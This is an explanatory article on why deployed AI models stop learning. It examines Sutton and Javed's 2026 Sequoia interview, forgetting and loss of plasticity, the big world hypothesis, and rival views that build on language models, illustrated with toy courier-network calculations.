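# Sutton and Javed on why AI models stop learning: the 2026 Sequoia interview and the evidence

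## The interview, and three ways a model can stop learning

Continual learning is learning that goes on for as long as a system runs, with no separate training phase. People and animals learn this way, but most AI models in use in 2026 do not. A company trains a model and releases it, and the conversations people then have with it do not change it. Richard Sutton and Khurram Javed think this is a basic defect, and in July 2026 they founded a company, Oak Lab, to build systems without it. They explained their reasons in *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, an episode of Training Data, the podcast of the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital. The interview lasts about 54 minutes and was released on 18 August 2026, according to the podcast's feed.

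Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning, in which an AI system learns by trial and error from rewards. He shared the 2024 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for that work (Constantin, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*, 2026). He went to the University of Alberta in 2003. He also led the Alberta office of DeepMind, Alphabet's AI laboratory, which Alphabet closed in January 2023 (Golob, *AI pioneer Richard Sutton announces new venture Open Mind Research*, 2023). Outside his specialty he is best known for "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay urging AI researchers to rely on methods that improve with more computation and to stop building human knowledge into their systems.

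Javed was Sutton's doctoral student. He says he had finished a master's degree under someone else and was heading for industry when a joint project with Sutton went so well that they turned it into a thesis proposal. He later wrote up the big world hypothesis, which underlies much of their case. It is the idea that the world is far more complex than any agent, so an agent's knowledge is always approximate and needs constant updating.

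Both men came to Oak Lab from Keen Technologies, software engineer John Carmack's AI company, with which Sutton had partnered in September 2023. They announced their departure on 13 July 2026. In his announcement, Sutton praised Carmack and Keen but called current deep learning methods "weak and inefficient" and said they needed new ideas more than adjustments. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents* places the company in Toronto and quotes its long-term goal, which is to build an agent with a trillion parameters that learns and plans in real time on 20 watts. No such agent exists yet. In the interview, Javed said that Oak Lab would start small and hire slowly, and that people shouldn't expect a new approach to achieve state-of-the-art performance right away.

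The two hosts, Sonya Huang and Alfred Lin, are investors at Sequoia, which has invested in companies on several sides of the argument. The firm's profile of Huang, Sequoia Capital's *Sonya Huang*, lists among her current companies OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the developers whose practice Sutton and Javed attack. Sequoia also took part in Keen's first funding round of $20 million, according to Amii's *John Carmack & Rich Sutton Partner to Accelerate AGI Development* (2023), an announcement by the Alberta institute where Sutton is chief scientific adviser. With Lightspeed Venture Partners, Sequoia led the $1.1 billion seed round of Ineffable Intelligence, a rival lab founded by Sutton's former student David Silver, according to Cooley's *Ineffable Intelligence Announces $1.1 Billion Seed Financing* (2026), an announcement by the law firm on the deal. Huang and Lin wrote Sequoia's statement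 about that investment, *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*.

Oak Lab was not on Huang's list in late August 2026. During the interview, Sutton said, "I talked to you guys about investing today", while making a point about how hard it is to know other people's minds. He didn't say whether the talk concerned an investment in Oak Lab. Huang pressed both guests more than once, especially on synthetic data and self-driving cars. She was already close to them on the main premise, as she predicts in her profile that systems that learn continuously will outstrip those that don't.

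### What happens when a network learns

A neural network is made of many simple connected units. Each unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum on, usually after a small adjustment. The weights, also called parameters, hold what the network has learned. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, has billions of them or more. When Sutton and Javed talk about learning, they mean changing the weights.

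A toy network with two weights is enough to show how that works, and also how it goes wrong. Suppose the network estimates what a courier charges. One weight stands for the basic price of a delivery and the other for the express surcharge:

estimate = (basic weight × 1) + (express weight × 1 if the parcel is express, 0 if not)

So far the network has been trained only on ordinary parcels, which cost $2. Its weights are 2 and 0, and it prices every ordinary parcel correctly. Now a $5 express parcel arrives. The network's estimate is $2, so the error is 3.

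To correct the error, the training program computes a gradient. This is a list with one number per weight, and each number measures how quickly the error (strictly, half the error squared) would grow if that weight went up slightly. A gradient step then moves every weight in the opposite direction, the one that shrinks the error. For a network this simple the rule comes out as:

new weight = old weight + step size × error × input

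The step size, also called the learning rate, sets how far a weight moves in response to one error. With a step size of 0.5, both weights rise by 0.5 × 3 × 1 = 1.5, to 3.5 and 1.5. The network's estimate for the express parcel is now exactly $5, but its estimate for an ordinary parcel, which was correct before the update, is now $3.50. Weights of 2 and 3 would give the right price for both.

A smaller step size only slows this down. At 0.1 the weights move to 2.3 and 0.3, so there is less damage but also less learning. If only express parcels follow, the weights still gradually approach the same 3.5 and 1.5 as before. Training on batches works better. A batch is a group of examples whose corrections the training program averages before it takes a step. If every batch holds one ordinary and one express parcel, the ordinary parcel's correction lowers the basic weight whenever it has risen too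 far, and after enough steps the weights settle at 2 and 3.

Real networks have many layers, and a weight in an early layer affects the output only through the later ones. Backpropagation is the standard method for calculating how much each weight, in any layer, contributed to an error. Training begins with random weights so that the units start out different from one another, which gives backpropagation a variety of units to adjust.

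Developers usually train a language model in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. In post-training, the developer keeps adjusting the weights, using a smaller and more selective set of examples and rewards, until the model answers questions and follows instructions well. The developer then deploys the model, meaning they release it for use. A deployed model still computes outputs from its weights, but the developer ordinarily takes no more gradient steps.

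If a user types the new express price into a conversation, the model can still use that price for the rest of the conversation. This is called in-context learning, where the model uses information in its current input without changing its weights.

### Frozen weights, forgetting and loss of plasticity

About 23 minutes into the interview, Huang asked whether today's assistants count as continual learners, given that they keep memories about her and do some in-context learning. "Their weights never change," Sutton answered. Javed was more specific a little later. He accepted any amount of pre-training, and post-training too, but objected that "we don't let them learn after that".

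"Let" is accurate for this first meaning of "stop learning" because developers choose to freeze the weights, and a network could still be trained with further gradient steps after its release. Huang offered a counterexample, the autocomplete model in the AI code editor Cursor, which changes in response to use. Javed agreed that this was continual learning of a kind and added a second Cursor model, Composer. As he understood it, Cursor collects data from many users and then makes one update from the whole batch. He objected that this is inefficient for a person who wants to teach their own copy of the model something specific without competing with 100,000 other users over what it learns. So Sutton's "never" applies to any one released version of a model, and the founders accept that some products already replace that version with one that has learned from use.

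Huang returned to the subject at about 39 minutes. She pointed out that anyone can already run naive updates on user data, and asked whether the missing piece is an algorithm or infrastructure and privacy. Javed said it was "absolutely an algorithmic gap", because updating a whole model on a single sample harms the knowledge already in it. Sutton called this catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier knowledge when a network trains on something new.

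The courier network did the same thing on a very small scale when it learned the express price and lost the ordinary one. Cursor's large batches avoid the problem as the mixed batch of parcels did. But Javed said that most uses supply a single stream of data, and that the naive update is destructive there. This claim differs from the one about frozen weights, and it makes freezing look more reasonable, because a developer who expects each update to damage the model has a good reason not to make any.

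The hosts then asked what the cure was, and Sutton's answer had two parts. The first was step-size optimization, in which the network learns a separate step size for each weight along with the weights themselves. Most step sizes would end up tiny, so a new example would barely change most of the network. In the courier network, if the step size were 0 for the basic weight and 1 for the express weight, the same error of 3 would lead to weights of 2 and 3, and both prices would be right after one step. It is hard to find those step sizes without knowing the answer beforehand. Sutton had already included learned step sizes in the design he presented in his 2025 NeurIPS talk, *The Oak Architecture*.

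The second part was generate and test, which means creating new random units, keeping the useful ones and replacing the rest. Sutton's example was continual backpropagation, an algorithm he and his colleagues had published in *Nature*. It works like ordinary backpropagation but keeps introducing units with new random weights. He explained that ordinary backpropagation has random weights only at the start, and the variety they provide "gets used up" as training goes on.

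Sutton was describing what researchers call loss of plasticity, though he didn't use the term. It is the gradual decline of a network's ability to learn new things as its training continues. This differs from forgetting, because a network that has used up its initial variety may still remember everything it has learned.

The update rule shows one way this can happen. Each correction is a multiple of the weight's input, so an ordinary parcel, whose express input is 0, never changes the express weight. In a network with several layers, each layer's inputs are the outputs of the layer before. If training makes a unit output 0 for every example, the weights applied to its output receive no corrections. With the most common type of unit, the weights that feed into it receive none either, so the unit usually keeps outputting 0.

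Sutton offered a remedy for loss of plasticity when he was asked about forgetting. In its summary of the episode, Sequoia Capital credited the ideas behind continual backpropagation with making catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". Sutton did describe forgetting that way, but the first cure he named was step-size optimization. He had probably moved on from the hosts' question to the larger one of what a network would need to learn indefinitely. He said that the two parts had to go together, and that combining them well was Oak Lab's work for the next couple of years.

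Each condition needs its own test. To check for frozen weights, an experimenter only has to compare the weights before and after a period of use. To measure forgetting, the experimenter trains a network on something new and then tests it again on the old material. Detecting loss of plasticity requires giving a long-trained network a new task and comparing how well it learns with how well a fresh network does. A network could pass either of the last two tests and fail the other.

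The remedies can't replace one another either. Setting every step size to zero would prevent forgetting, but it would also prevent learning. New random units help a network learn, but they don't by themselves keep the old weights from changing.

Huang also asked whether the new algorithms could work on the language models that companies are now scaling up. Javed thought they could, but only if someone used them to train a new foundation model (a large general-purpose model of the kind these companies build on) from scratch. He did not believe that anyone could simply start updating an existing model with these methods, because they have to learn how to learn while the model is acquiring its knowledge.

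## Sutton and Javed's case that learning should never stop

Sutton thinks the phrase "continual learning" is redundant. He said in Sequoia Capital's interview that nobody would have needed the adjective before the current AI boom, because people took it for granted that learning never stops. That is why he sees frozen weights as the fundamental gap in language models. When Huang asked whether changing a small number of weights would be enough, Sutton pointed to all the new concepts that had formed in a language model as its weights changed, and said this shouldn't happen "just once".

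Sutton doesn't object to giving a system knowledge in advance. What an agent learns today is its prior knowledge tomorrow, so he thinks prior knowledge and learning should complement each other. He expects people to copy a robot that already knows a lot and let the copy keep learning. Javed's tolerance of pre-training is consistent with this view, since both men object to systems that stop learning.

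They gave their reasons in pieces, over two podcasts and several papers. Put in order, and at its strongest, the argument goes like this:

1. The world is far more complex than any agent in it, not least because it contains other agents.
2. So no agent can hold an accurate model of the whole world. Its knowledge is approximate, and often badly so.
3. An agent with limited capacity does best when its approximations fit the part of the world it is in, at the expense of the parts it isn't in.
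4. Nobody can know beforehand what that part will be like, so nobody can supply the right approximations before the agent starts work.
5. The agent can acquire them only by changing its weights.
6. Therefore an agent that is to do well must go on changing its weights for as long as it runs.

The point about not knowing beforehand comes mainly from Sutton's earlier interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Richard Sutton* (September 2025). Patel described a new employee who gradually learns what clients prefer and how the company works. Sutton replied that people become useful at a job because they encounter their own particular part of the world there, and that no one could have given them all of that knowledge in advance. Neither Sutton nor Javed spent much time on the claim that only weights will work, which is the easiest of their claims to doubt.

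### A world bigger than any agent

Most of the argument depends on the big world hypothesis. In their 2024 paper on the hypothesis, Javed and Sutton claim that in many decision problems the agent is orders of magnitude smaller than its environment, according to *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which quotes their definition. Sutton went further in the interview and spoke of any agent. Javed had already presented the idea in a March 2023 talk. According to Amii's summary of the talk, such a small agent can't represent the best policy (its rule for choosing actions) even with infinite data.

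The courier network can show why limited capacity is a reason to keep learning. Suppose it has only one weight, the basic price, and no input for location. Parcels cost $2 in the city and $6 in the hills. If the weight has to stay fixed and half the parcels come from each place, the best value is 4, and the network is wrong by $2 every time. Now suppose the network keeps learning, with a step size of 0.5, and spends a long time in the city before moving to the hills. Its first estimate there is wrong by $4, the next by $2, then by $1 and so on. Over 100 hill parcels, its errors add up to about $8, compared with $200 for the fixed network.

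Only the network's location changed in this example, but for a network this small, the effect is the same as if prices had changed. *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (2024) describes the general case, in which the world appears non-stationary to an agent of limited capacity, as if its rules kept changing. Learning helps only if the network stays in one place for a while. If city and hill parcels alternated, the learning network would be wrong by about $2.67 each time, which is worse than not learning at all. People usually keep a job or home long enough for Sutton and Javed's argument to apply, but a service that answers a different stranger every few seconds is closer to the alternating case.

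Sutton considers it obvious that the world will always be too big, because it contains many other agents. To predict another agent exactly, you would need to store everything that affects its behaviour. If its memory is as large as yours and full of different things, the copy would fill your memory and leave no space for anything else. Javed said it was "trivial" that two of the largest systems in the world could not model each other, since they would be equally complex. *Embedded Agency* (2019), by Demski and Garrabrant, contains an earlier version of this reasoning, about an imaginary agent called Emmy. Emmy is part of her environment, so she must be smaller than it and can't keep an accurate, detailed model of it in her head.

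This only rules out perfect models, while the hypothesis depends on the stronger claim that the errors matter. People have only very rough models of one another, yet they predict each other well enough to drive on the same road. A rough model might likewise be good enough for a given task without further learning.

Bigger computers won't necessarily close the gap. Javed's example already concerns the largest systems there are. However big the biggest agent gets, a second one of the same size will be just as hard for it to model, and the progress that enlarges one will usually enlarge the other. *Learning in a Small/Big World* (2020) formalizes this race in a theorem about a decision-maker with limited memory. A number, h, compares the growth of the world's complexity with the growth of the decision-maker's resources. If the resources grow faster (h below 1), its losses shrink towards zero.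 If they don't (h of 1 or more), it ends up ignoring almost all the possible states of the world, and under one further assumption its performance eventually gets worse even while its memory grows. The theorem doesn't establish which case the real world belongs to, and a technology company whose models grow quickly could reasonably bet on the first.

*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* contrasts the big world hypothesis with the "platonic representation hypothesis" of Huh and colleagues, which holds that a single underlying function produces reality and that larger models, trained on more tasks, get closer to it. An agent with that function in its weights could go straight from training into the real world. This might well work for physics. It is harder to see how it would work for Patel's new employee, because an assistant has to learn on the job, not from general laws, which supplier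 its employer has stopped trusting.

Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), mostly from Sutton's university, have tried to prove in *The World Is Bigger!* that an agent in a big world must keep learning. They treat the agent as a pattern inside a larger computation, and illustrate this with Conway's Game of Life, a grid of black and white cells whose simple rules are enough to run any computer program. An agent inside such a grid occupies a finite number of cells, so there is behaviour it can't produce, whatever its size. This result is solid and supports the first two premises.

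Their second theorem is closer to the conclusion: an agent of this kind is suboptimal if it stops learning. But it applies only to agents with a particular goal, which the researchers call interactivity. In the version that an agent can estimate for itself, it is roughly

interactivity = sum over future steps of (squared error of a frozen predictor − squared error of a learning predictor)

The agent scores well if it seeks out experiences that it can predict only by learning. An agent that has stopped learning is identical to its own frozen copy, so the difference is zero. The theorem is correct, but the goal already rewards learning, so the proof doesn't carry over to an agent whose goal is to deliver parcels.

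The accompanying experiment is more informative. Lewandowski and colleagues gave the agent nothing to observe except its own actions and let it pursue interactivity. Deep networks with a standard nonlinear unit failed to sustain interactivity, while deep networks with purely linear units succeeded and did better with more layers. All of these networks were allowed to keep learning. The result fits Javed's claim that the gap is algorithmic, although the task is artificial and very different from anything a language model does.

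### Whether the weights have to change

Suppose that an agent's knowledge is always approximate and has to follow its surroundings. Does it follow that its weights must change?

Suppose the courier network in the hills example has a new input, the price of the previous parcel, and its weights are frozen at 1 for this input and 0 for the basic price. Its estimate is then always the previous parcel's price. When it arrives in the hills, it is wrong by $4 on the first parcel and right on every parcel after that. Its total error is half that of the network that kept learning, even though its weights stayed the same. The change was in its state, the information it carries from one moment to the next.

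With a step size of 1, the learning network would have made exactly the same estimates as the other design, because its weight would have jumped to the latest price each time. Both designs would have used the same number in the same way, but stored it in different places. Lewandowski and colleagues don't separate the two designs either. In their formal model, an agent has an internal state and a rule for updating it, and they suggest thinking of the state as the network's parameters and the rule as its learning algorithm. Their theorems therefore can't show that weights, as opposed to some other part of the agent, have to change. In principle, a frozen network with a large enough memory could run any learning procedure, much as an ordinary computer runs a training program without changing the program.

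Researchers in Sutton's own field have made this objection. The host of the podcast TalkRL talked to several of them at the 2025 Reinforcement Learning Conference in Edmonton, just after a lecture by Sutton. One of them, Jake Beck, said that language models already learn within their activations, the outputs of their units as they process a text. Javed conceded part of this to Huang and Lin. He said that more context changes a model's state and that a trained model can use it, but he insisted that "you still need to be able to update the weights".

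He could defend that on two grounds. The first is that a frozen network can use its state only in ways its training prepared it for. The courier with a memory did well because someone who knew that the last price was a good guide to the next had set the right weight to 1. If prices in the hills had depended on the day of the week, the courier would have repeated the same mistakes forever. Sutton made a similar argument to Patel when he said that a language model is never surprised, because it makes no adjustment when something unexpected happens. Patel objected that a model working on a maths problem will often notice that its approach is wrong and try another. Sutton repeated his claim, but Patel had the better argument on this point, because a change of approach in mid-problem is an adjustment, even if it disappears when the conversation ends.

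The second reason is that context is limited, and an assistant's context would have to hold everything it had learned since its release in a form it could still use. Sutton told Patel that in a continual learner this information "just goes into the weights". Weights are finite too, but a large model has a great many of them, and training has already organised them to store knowledge compactly.

Both are reasonable points about engineering, and they turn the claim about weights into a question of how much a model can absorb through its context, and for how long. Experiments can answer that question, but the answer doesn't follow from the size of the world.

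Javed's own argument for changing the weights was a medical example. Some people lose proprioception, the sense of how their body is positioned. At first they can't walk, he said, because their way of walking depends on it. Over two or three years, they learn to walk again by looking at their feet. Javed named no patient or medical study to support these details.

If he is right about the facts, this example, unlike the courier's memory, shows a brain rebuilding a basic skill around a different sense after something that had been true for 20 years stopped being true. A change that takes years and then lasts looks much more like new weights than like new context. But this is evidence about how brains adapt. A network trained on many kinds of sensor failure and then frozen might switch to vision within seconds. Its engineer would be stuck only if a failure occurred that nobody had thought to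 include. So the example best supports the fourth premise, that nobody can anticipate everything.

### The bitter lesson, for and against language models

A second argument comes from Sutton's best-known essay, *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), in which he looked back over 70 years of AI research and found the same pattern in several fields. Researchers built their own understanding of a problem into their programs, which was satisfying and helped for a while, but then progress levelled off. The breakthrough came from people who had relied on more computation instead. In chess, the program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 used massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. The same happened in Go 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words and the human vocal tract,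 and in computer vision, learned networks displaced hand-designed ways of finding edges and shapes.

Sutton argues that computation keeps getting cheaper, so methods that can use more of it will eventually overtake those that can't. He named two methods that seem to scale without limit, search and learning. The lesson is bitter because researchers were fond of the approach that loses.

Large language models are an awkward case, and Sutton counts them on both sides. They can use enormous amounts of computation and got much better by doing so, as the essay would lead us to expect. But they learn from human writing, which is in limited supply. In the 2026 interview he said the models could turn out to be an example of relying too much on human knowledge until it holds you back. He had told Patel that he expects systems that learn from experience to overtake them, which would be another instance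 of the lesson. That hasn't happened yet, so for now language models are better evidence for the lesson's claim about computation than for its claim about human knowledge.

Patel asked why an AI couldn't start as a language model and then learn from experience. Sutton granted that starting from human knowledge didn't have to be bad in principle, but said it had always turned out badly in practice. He speculated that this was because people get locked into that approach. Later he called the bitter lesson "an empirical observation about a particular period in history", which needn't hold for the next 70 years. That seems the right way to treat it, since the evidence for it is a good track record in cases that Sutton chose himself.

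The essay is a case against building in human knowledge, and it becomes a case against freezing a model only when combined with the big world hypothesis. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, is a favourite example of Sutton's because it learned from its own play rather than from human games. Yet a developer could train such a program, freeze it and still have a superhuman chess player, because chess is a small world with fixed rules.

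In 2025 Sutton made another objection, which would still apply if developers unfroze their models. To learn during use, a system has to find out whether it did the right thing, and reinforcement learning uses reward for this. Sutton told Patel that a language model has no goal, so there is no right thing for it to say and it has nothing to learn from afterwards. He therefore denied that its knowledge could even serve as a starting point, a much harsher view than his remarks about friendship a year later. Patel answered that developers already give models the goal of solving maths problems, and that one had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton thought mathematics was different, because working out the consequences of given assumptions is not the same as finding out how the physical world behaves.

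He also said that a language model makes no real prediction of what its user will say next. This is wrong if taken literally, because a language model assigns probabilities to whatever text comes next, including a user's reply, and it could learn from its errors. But part of Sutton's complaint is still valid, because an error in predicting the user's words doesn't show whether the model's advice was any good.

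Sutton still called language models an amazing breakthrough, but said he was frustrated that people treat a part of intelligence as the whole. He guessed that fluent use of language is "like 20 percent or a quarter of intelligence". That is an opinion, since there is no agreed way to measure the share and he didn't propose one. He had described language to Patel as a small veneer on top of what people have in common with squirrels, which suggests a lower number.

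### The Alberta Plan and OaK

Sutton, Bowling and Pilarski (2022) set out an alternative in *The Alberta Plan for AI Research*. They listed twelve steps towards an agent that learns to predict and control what it senses, and gave themselves five to ten years. One of their principles is "temporal uniformity", which means that the agent's algorithms treat every moment alike, with no special training periods. If the agent learns at all, it learns at every time step, and the same goes for planning.

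Javed's willingness to allow any amount of pre-training departs from the principle of temporal uniformity, because pre-training is clearly a special period. Sutton and colleagues described the principle as partly a discipline they impose on themselves, and accepted that it may sometimes be better to break it.

The first two steps of the plan match the two remedies for forgetting that Sutton offered Huang and Lin. Step one covers learned step sizes in the simplest setting, where the network's features (the quantities it uses to describe its input) are given and fixed. Step two, "Supervised feature finding", is a form of generate and test. In the interview Sutton called this step "continual deep learning" and said it was almost the most important one because it makes everything else possible. He said an agent that can do it can keep its model of the world up to date. Four years into the plan,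 step two is still unfinished, though Sutton and colleagues warned that researchers would take the steps out of order.

The next four steps extend this kind of learning to predicting and acting over time. The agent then learns to plan by using a model of the world to simulate possible actions. Sutton told Huang and Lin that no system in the field learns a model and then plans with it, though he allowed that there might be a counterexample. DeepMind's MuZero is one, since it learned a model of each game it played and planned with it. Javed's narrower claim, that no system does this with abstractions it has discovered for itself, is easier to defend.

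The OaK architecture, step eleven, is a design for doing so. Imagine a delivery robot, and suppose that one of the features it has learned is high whenever it is at the depot. OaK would handle that feature as follows:

1. The robot sets itself a subtask, which is to reach a point where the feature is high without giving up too much of its ordinary reward on the way.
2. By practising, it learns an "option", meaning a way of behaving together with a rule for when to stop. Here the option amounts to "go to the depot".
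3. It learns a model of the option, which predicts where it will end up and how much reward it will collect on the way.
4. It plans with that model, so that a trip of several thousand small movements counts as a single step.

All four processes run continuously, for many features at once. Step ten of the plan already contains this sequence, and OaK adds a constant check on what has proved useful. If the model of an option never helps with planning, the agent eventually deletes the model, the option and the subtask, and tries another feature. The agent is supposed to arrive at concepts this way that suit its own part of the world, without anyone choosing them. Sutton's everyday example is flying from one city to another, which people plan as one action although it consists of many muscle movements.

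It is still a design. Sutton and colleagues wrote that the last steps were less concrete than the others and would probably change a lot. They also wrote that perception, the part of the agent that keeps track of its current situation, was perhaps the least understood.

Some who heard Sutton's lecture in Edmonton thought the design broke his own rule. Beck found it odd that he warned against building in structure and then presented so much of it. Another researcher, Alex Goldie, argued that a sufficiently flexible system with enough data would develop planning and the rest by itself if a task required them, and cited language models as evidence. Sutton has a partial answer. Under the essay's rule, researchers should build in only the methods an agent uses to make discoveries, and OaK leaves the agent to discover the features, subtasks and options. But the use of subtasks and options is itself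 one group's idea of how a mind should organise its knowledge, and Sutton had objected to chess and speech recognition researchers building in ideas of that kind.

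## The case for building on language models

Huang, who interviewed Sutton and Javed for Sequoia Capital, said that AI products now keep skills useful to everybody in a model's weights and information about one person in its context. She asked whether that was the wrong way to think about learning. Some researchers think this division is roughly right, and that developers can train a new version when they want the weights to hold more. Others agree with Sutton and Javed that weights should keep changing, but want to start with the language models companies already have.

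### Six months of work in one context

In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, a June 2026 essay from the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel sets out the case for relying on context, though it is not his own view. AI laboratories are training models on millions of tasks whose results a computer can check. They hope the models will develop a general ability to find their way in unfamiliar situations, make plans and recover from mistakes. Patel estimates that a model in training learns about a millionth as efficiently from its data as a person does, but training happens once and its cost is spread across billions of conversations. Models learn much faster within a conversation, and they are improving. Employers often say that a new employee takes six months to become useful, so perhaps a model could keep six months of experience on the job in its context.

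That would meet Sutton's point about the new employee without changing a single weight. It would also take a lot of memory. As a language model reads, it stores a set of numbers for every token, which is a word or part of a word. Patel works out the cost for Llama 3 70B, a model from Meta with 70 billion weights. Its context takes up 320 kilobytes per token. Meta trained it on 15 trillion tokens and stored each weight in 16 bits, so the weights take up

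70 billion × 16 bits ÷ 15 trillion tokens ≈ 0.075 bits per token

The context therefore uses about 35 million times as much storage per token as the weights do. Dan Biderman, co-founder of the startup Engram, predicts in Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning* that people will soon generate tens of millions of tokens a day. At 10 million a day, the context from 125 working days would take up 400 terabytes, nearly 3,000 times the size of Llama's weights. Newer designs store context more compactly, and Patel expects more progress, but they still need to improve a great deal.

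An assistant can write notes and search them later instead of keeping everything in context. Biderman thinks notes are valuable, but says the difficulty is knowing what to search for. Engram's other founder, Jessy Lin, gives the example of hearing about a colleague's research and remembering something related that nobody had asked about. She thinks such associations can only come from a model's weights. That is too strong, since an assistant could search its notes whenever a new topic came up, but it would still have to guess the right search terms.

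Patel doubts that notes can pass on a skill at all. He imagines a music school where one student tries the saxophone, writes down what went wrong and hands the notes to another student who has never played. The argument is a good one for skills like playing the saxophone, but only some office work depends on such skills. A new employee can learn from a note which supplier the company distrusts, but probably not how to write a contract that a particular client will accept.

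For anything that doesn't fit into context or notes, the developer can train and release another model. In June 2025, Interconnects' *What comes next with reinforcement learning* predicted several years of frequent releases that would "feel like continual learning", and distinguished them from a model that updates its own weights after noticing a failure. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) interviewed three researchers at smaller AI companies: John Schulman of Thinking Machines, who co-founded OpenAI, Beren Millidge of Zyphra, and Charlie O'Neill of Baseten. According to a Chinese news report on the discussion, 张's *我们距离RSI还有多远* ("How far are we from RSI?"), all three expected the gap between new models to shrink from three months to a week, then a day, and eventually an hour, at which point they would consider continual learning solved.

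Amii points out that developers usually get better results by retraining a model from scratch on all the data, old and new, than by adding the new data to an existing model, and that retraining a large model this way can cost millions of dollars. A company with hundreds of millions of users can afford that when a programming language changes for all of them, but not every time one user changes jobs. Frequent retraining therefore doesn't solve the problem in Sutton's example of the new employee.

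### Human data as a starting point

Patel thinks that what a model learns while in use has to get back into its weights, but he disagrees with Sutton about where to begin. *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (Patel, 2025) first restates Sutton's case and supports it with an argument from the bitter lesson: most of the computation a language model uses goes into running it for users, and the model learns nothing from it.

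He then argued that imitation and reinforcement learning are not opposites. Predicting the next token, he wrote, is reinforcement learning with one-token episodes, in which the model guesses and gets a reward based on how good the guess was. The comparison leaves out something Sutton cares about, which is that a reinforcement learner's action affects what happens next, while a training text continues the same way whatever the model guesses.

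Patel's practical argument is better. When a model attempts a long task and learns only whether it passed or failed, it gets at most one bit of information, even if the attempt ran to tens of thousands of tokens. If its chance of passing is p, the average is

information per attempt = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

A pass-or-fail result carries one bit of information when the model passes half the time, but only about 0.011 bits when it passes one time in a thousand. A network with random weights writes gibberish and would practically never solve an olympiad problem, so it would have nothing to learn from. A model trained on a great deal of human mathematics will sometimes succeed, and reinforcement learning can then make the successful approach more likely. Laboratories trained their gold-medal olympiad models this way. Patel wrote that nobody knew how to do it from scratch, although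 David Silver's company is now trying to do it without human data.

Patel cites AlphaGo against Sutton's claim that starting from human knowledge turns out badly in practice. AlphaGo learned from human games before it played against itself. AlphaZero used no human games and was stronger, though it also needed much more computation. But AlphaGo was already superhuman, so the human games can't have done much harm. Patel borrows a comparison from Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder of OpenAI, who likened training data to fossil fuels. Fossil fuels will run out, but nobody could have gone straight from water wheels to solar panels. Patel expects language models to reach human-level general intelligence first, and then to build successors that follow Sutton's vision.

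Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, also replied to Sutton that October, in the blog post *Animals vs Ghosts* (2025). He noted that researchers routinely ask whether an idea is "bitter lesson pilled" and assume that language models are. He partly agreed with Sutton that they are not, because people choose the training data, select the fine-tuning examples and design the rewards, and each step adds human bias (summarised in TBPN Digest, *Andrej Karpathy weighs in on whether LLMs are truly 'bitter lesson' compliant*, 2025).

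Karpathy objected to the idea that animals show how AI could learn without imitating human writing. He argued that evolution has already shaped an animal's brain by birth, and that random interaction with the world could not produce an animal's abilities within one lifetime. Companies can't rerun evolution, so they train models to imitate human writing instead. He told Patel, in an interview that Willison quotes, that these models are more like "ghosts or spirits" than animals. He added that people could and should make them a bit more animal-like over time.

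This is a good reason not to start with a blank network, but it doesn't justify freezing a trained one, since animals with highly evolved brains still learn all their lives. Evolution can't have supplied the equivalent of finished weights either, because the human genome contains less than a gigabyte of information, far too little to specify the strength of some 100 trillion connections in the brain. Most of what we inherit must be a way of growing and learning, which is closer to what Sutton and Javed want to build. Karpathy also counted continual learning among the things current models lack, in an interview that Willison (2025) covers in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*.

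### Teaching a finished model something new

If a language model is to be the starting point, somebody has to find a way of updating it. Patel's June 2026 essay favours on-policy self-distillation, which uses a model's in-context learning to train its weights. Suppose a user has told an assistant that express parcels now cost $5. With that conversation in its context, the model gives the right price. Without it, the same model still says $2. The method treats the first version as a teacher and the second as a student:

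1. The student attempts a task without seeing the conversation.
2. The teacher, which can see it, assigns its own probabilities to the possible next tokens at every point in the student's attempt.
3. The training program changes the weights so that the student's probabilities move towards the teacher's.

After enough of this training, the model should know the price in any conversation. Patel sees two advantages over ordinary reinforcement learning. Nobody has to check the result of the task, and the student gets a correction for every token instead of one reward at the end. The method is weaker when the student makes an early mistake, because everything it writes afterwards follows from an error the teacher would never have made. Patel mentions a variant in which the teacher rewrites the rest of the attempt.

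He also hopes the method will avoid forgetting by changing the model only as much as necessary. But according to 张, O'Neill said that in his experience both this kind of self-distillation and ordinary fine-tuning lead to catastrophic forgetting after several hundred small updates. Reinforcement learning updates change the weights less, so they preserve more but can't add much new knowledge.

Engram avoids part of the problem by keeping most of the model unchanged. It trains adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to a frozen model. In the best-known kind, LoRA, a large table of weights stays fixed, and training adjusts only a correction to it, which is the product of two much thinner tables. For a table of 1,000 by 1,000 weights, the thinner tables might be 1,000 by 8 and 8 by 1,000, which leaves 16,000 new numbers to learn instead of a million.

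The company trains a separate model for each team that uses it, because much of what people want a model to learn is private, and some of it conflicts, as when two firms want the same task done in different ways. Biderman says a model trained this way can use 100 tokens to answer a question for which the best ordinary models would need 100,000. He was talking about his own product, and the comparison must depend heavily on the question, but a model that has learned a company's documents should be cheaper to run than one that rereads them every time.

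This is close to what Javed said he wanted when he complained about sharing Cursor's updates with 100,000 other people. It probably wouldn't satisfy him and Sutton, because Sutton wants a model to go on forming new concepts, and an adapter mostly redirects concepts the model already has. An adapter may well be enough to learn how a company hires people, but not to learn a new science. The founders of Engram don't claim to have settled what to store where. Biderman called it "an unsolved problem" and said that keeping facts in the weights is awkward when the facts keep changing.

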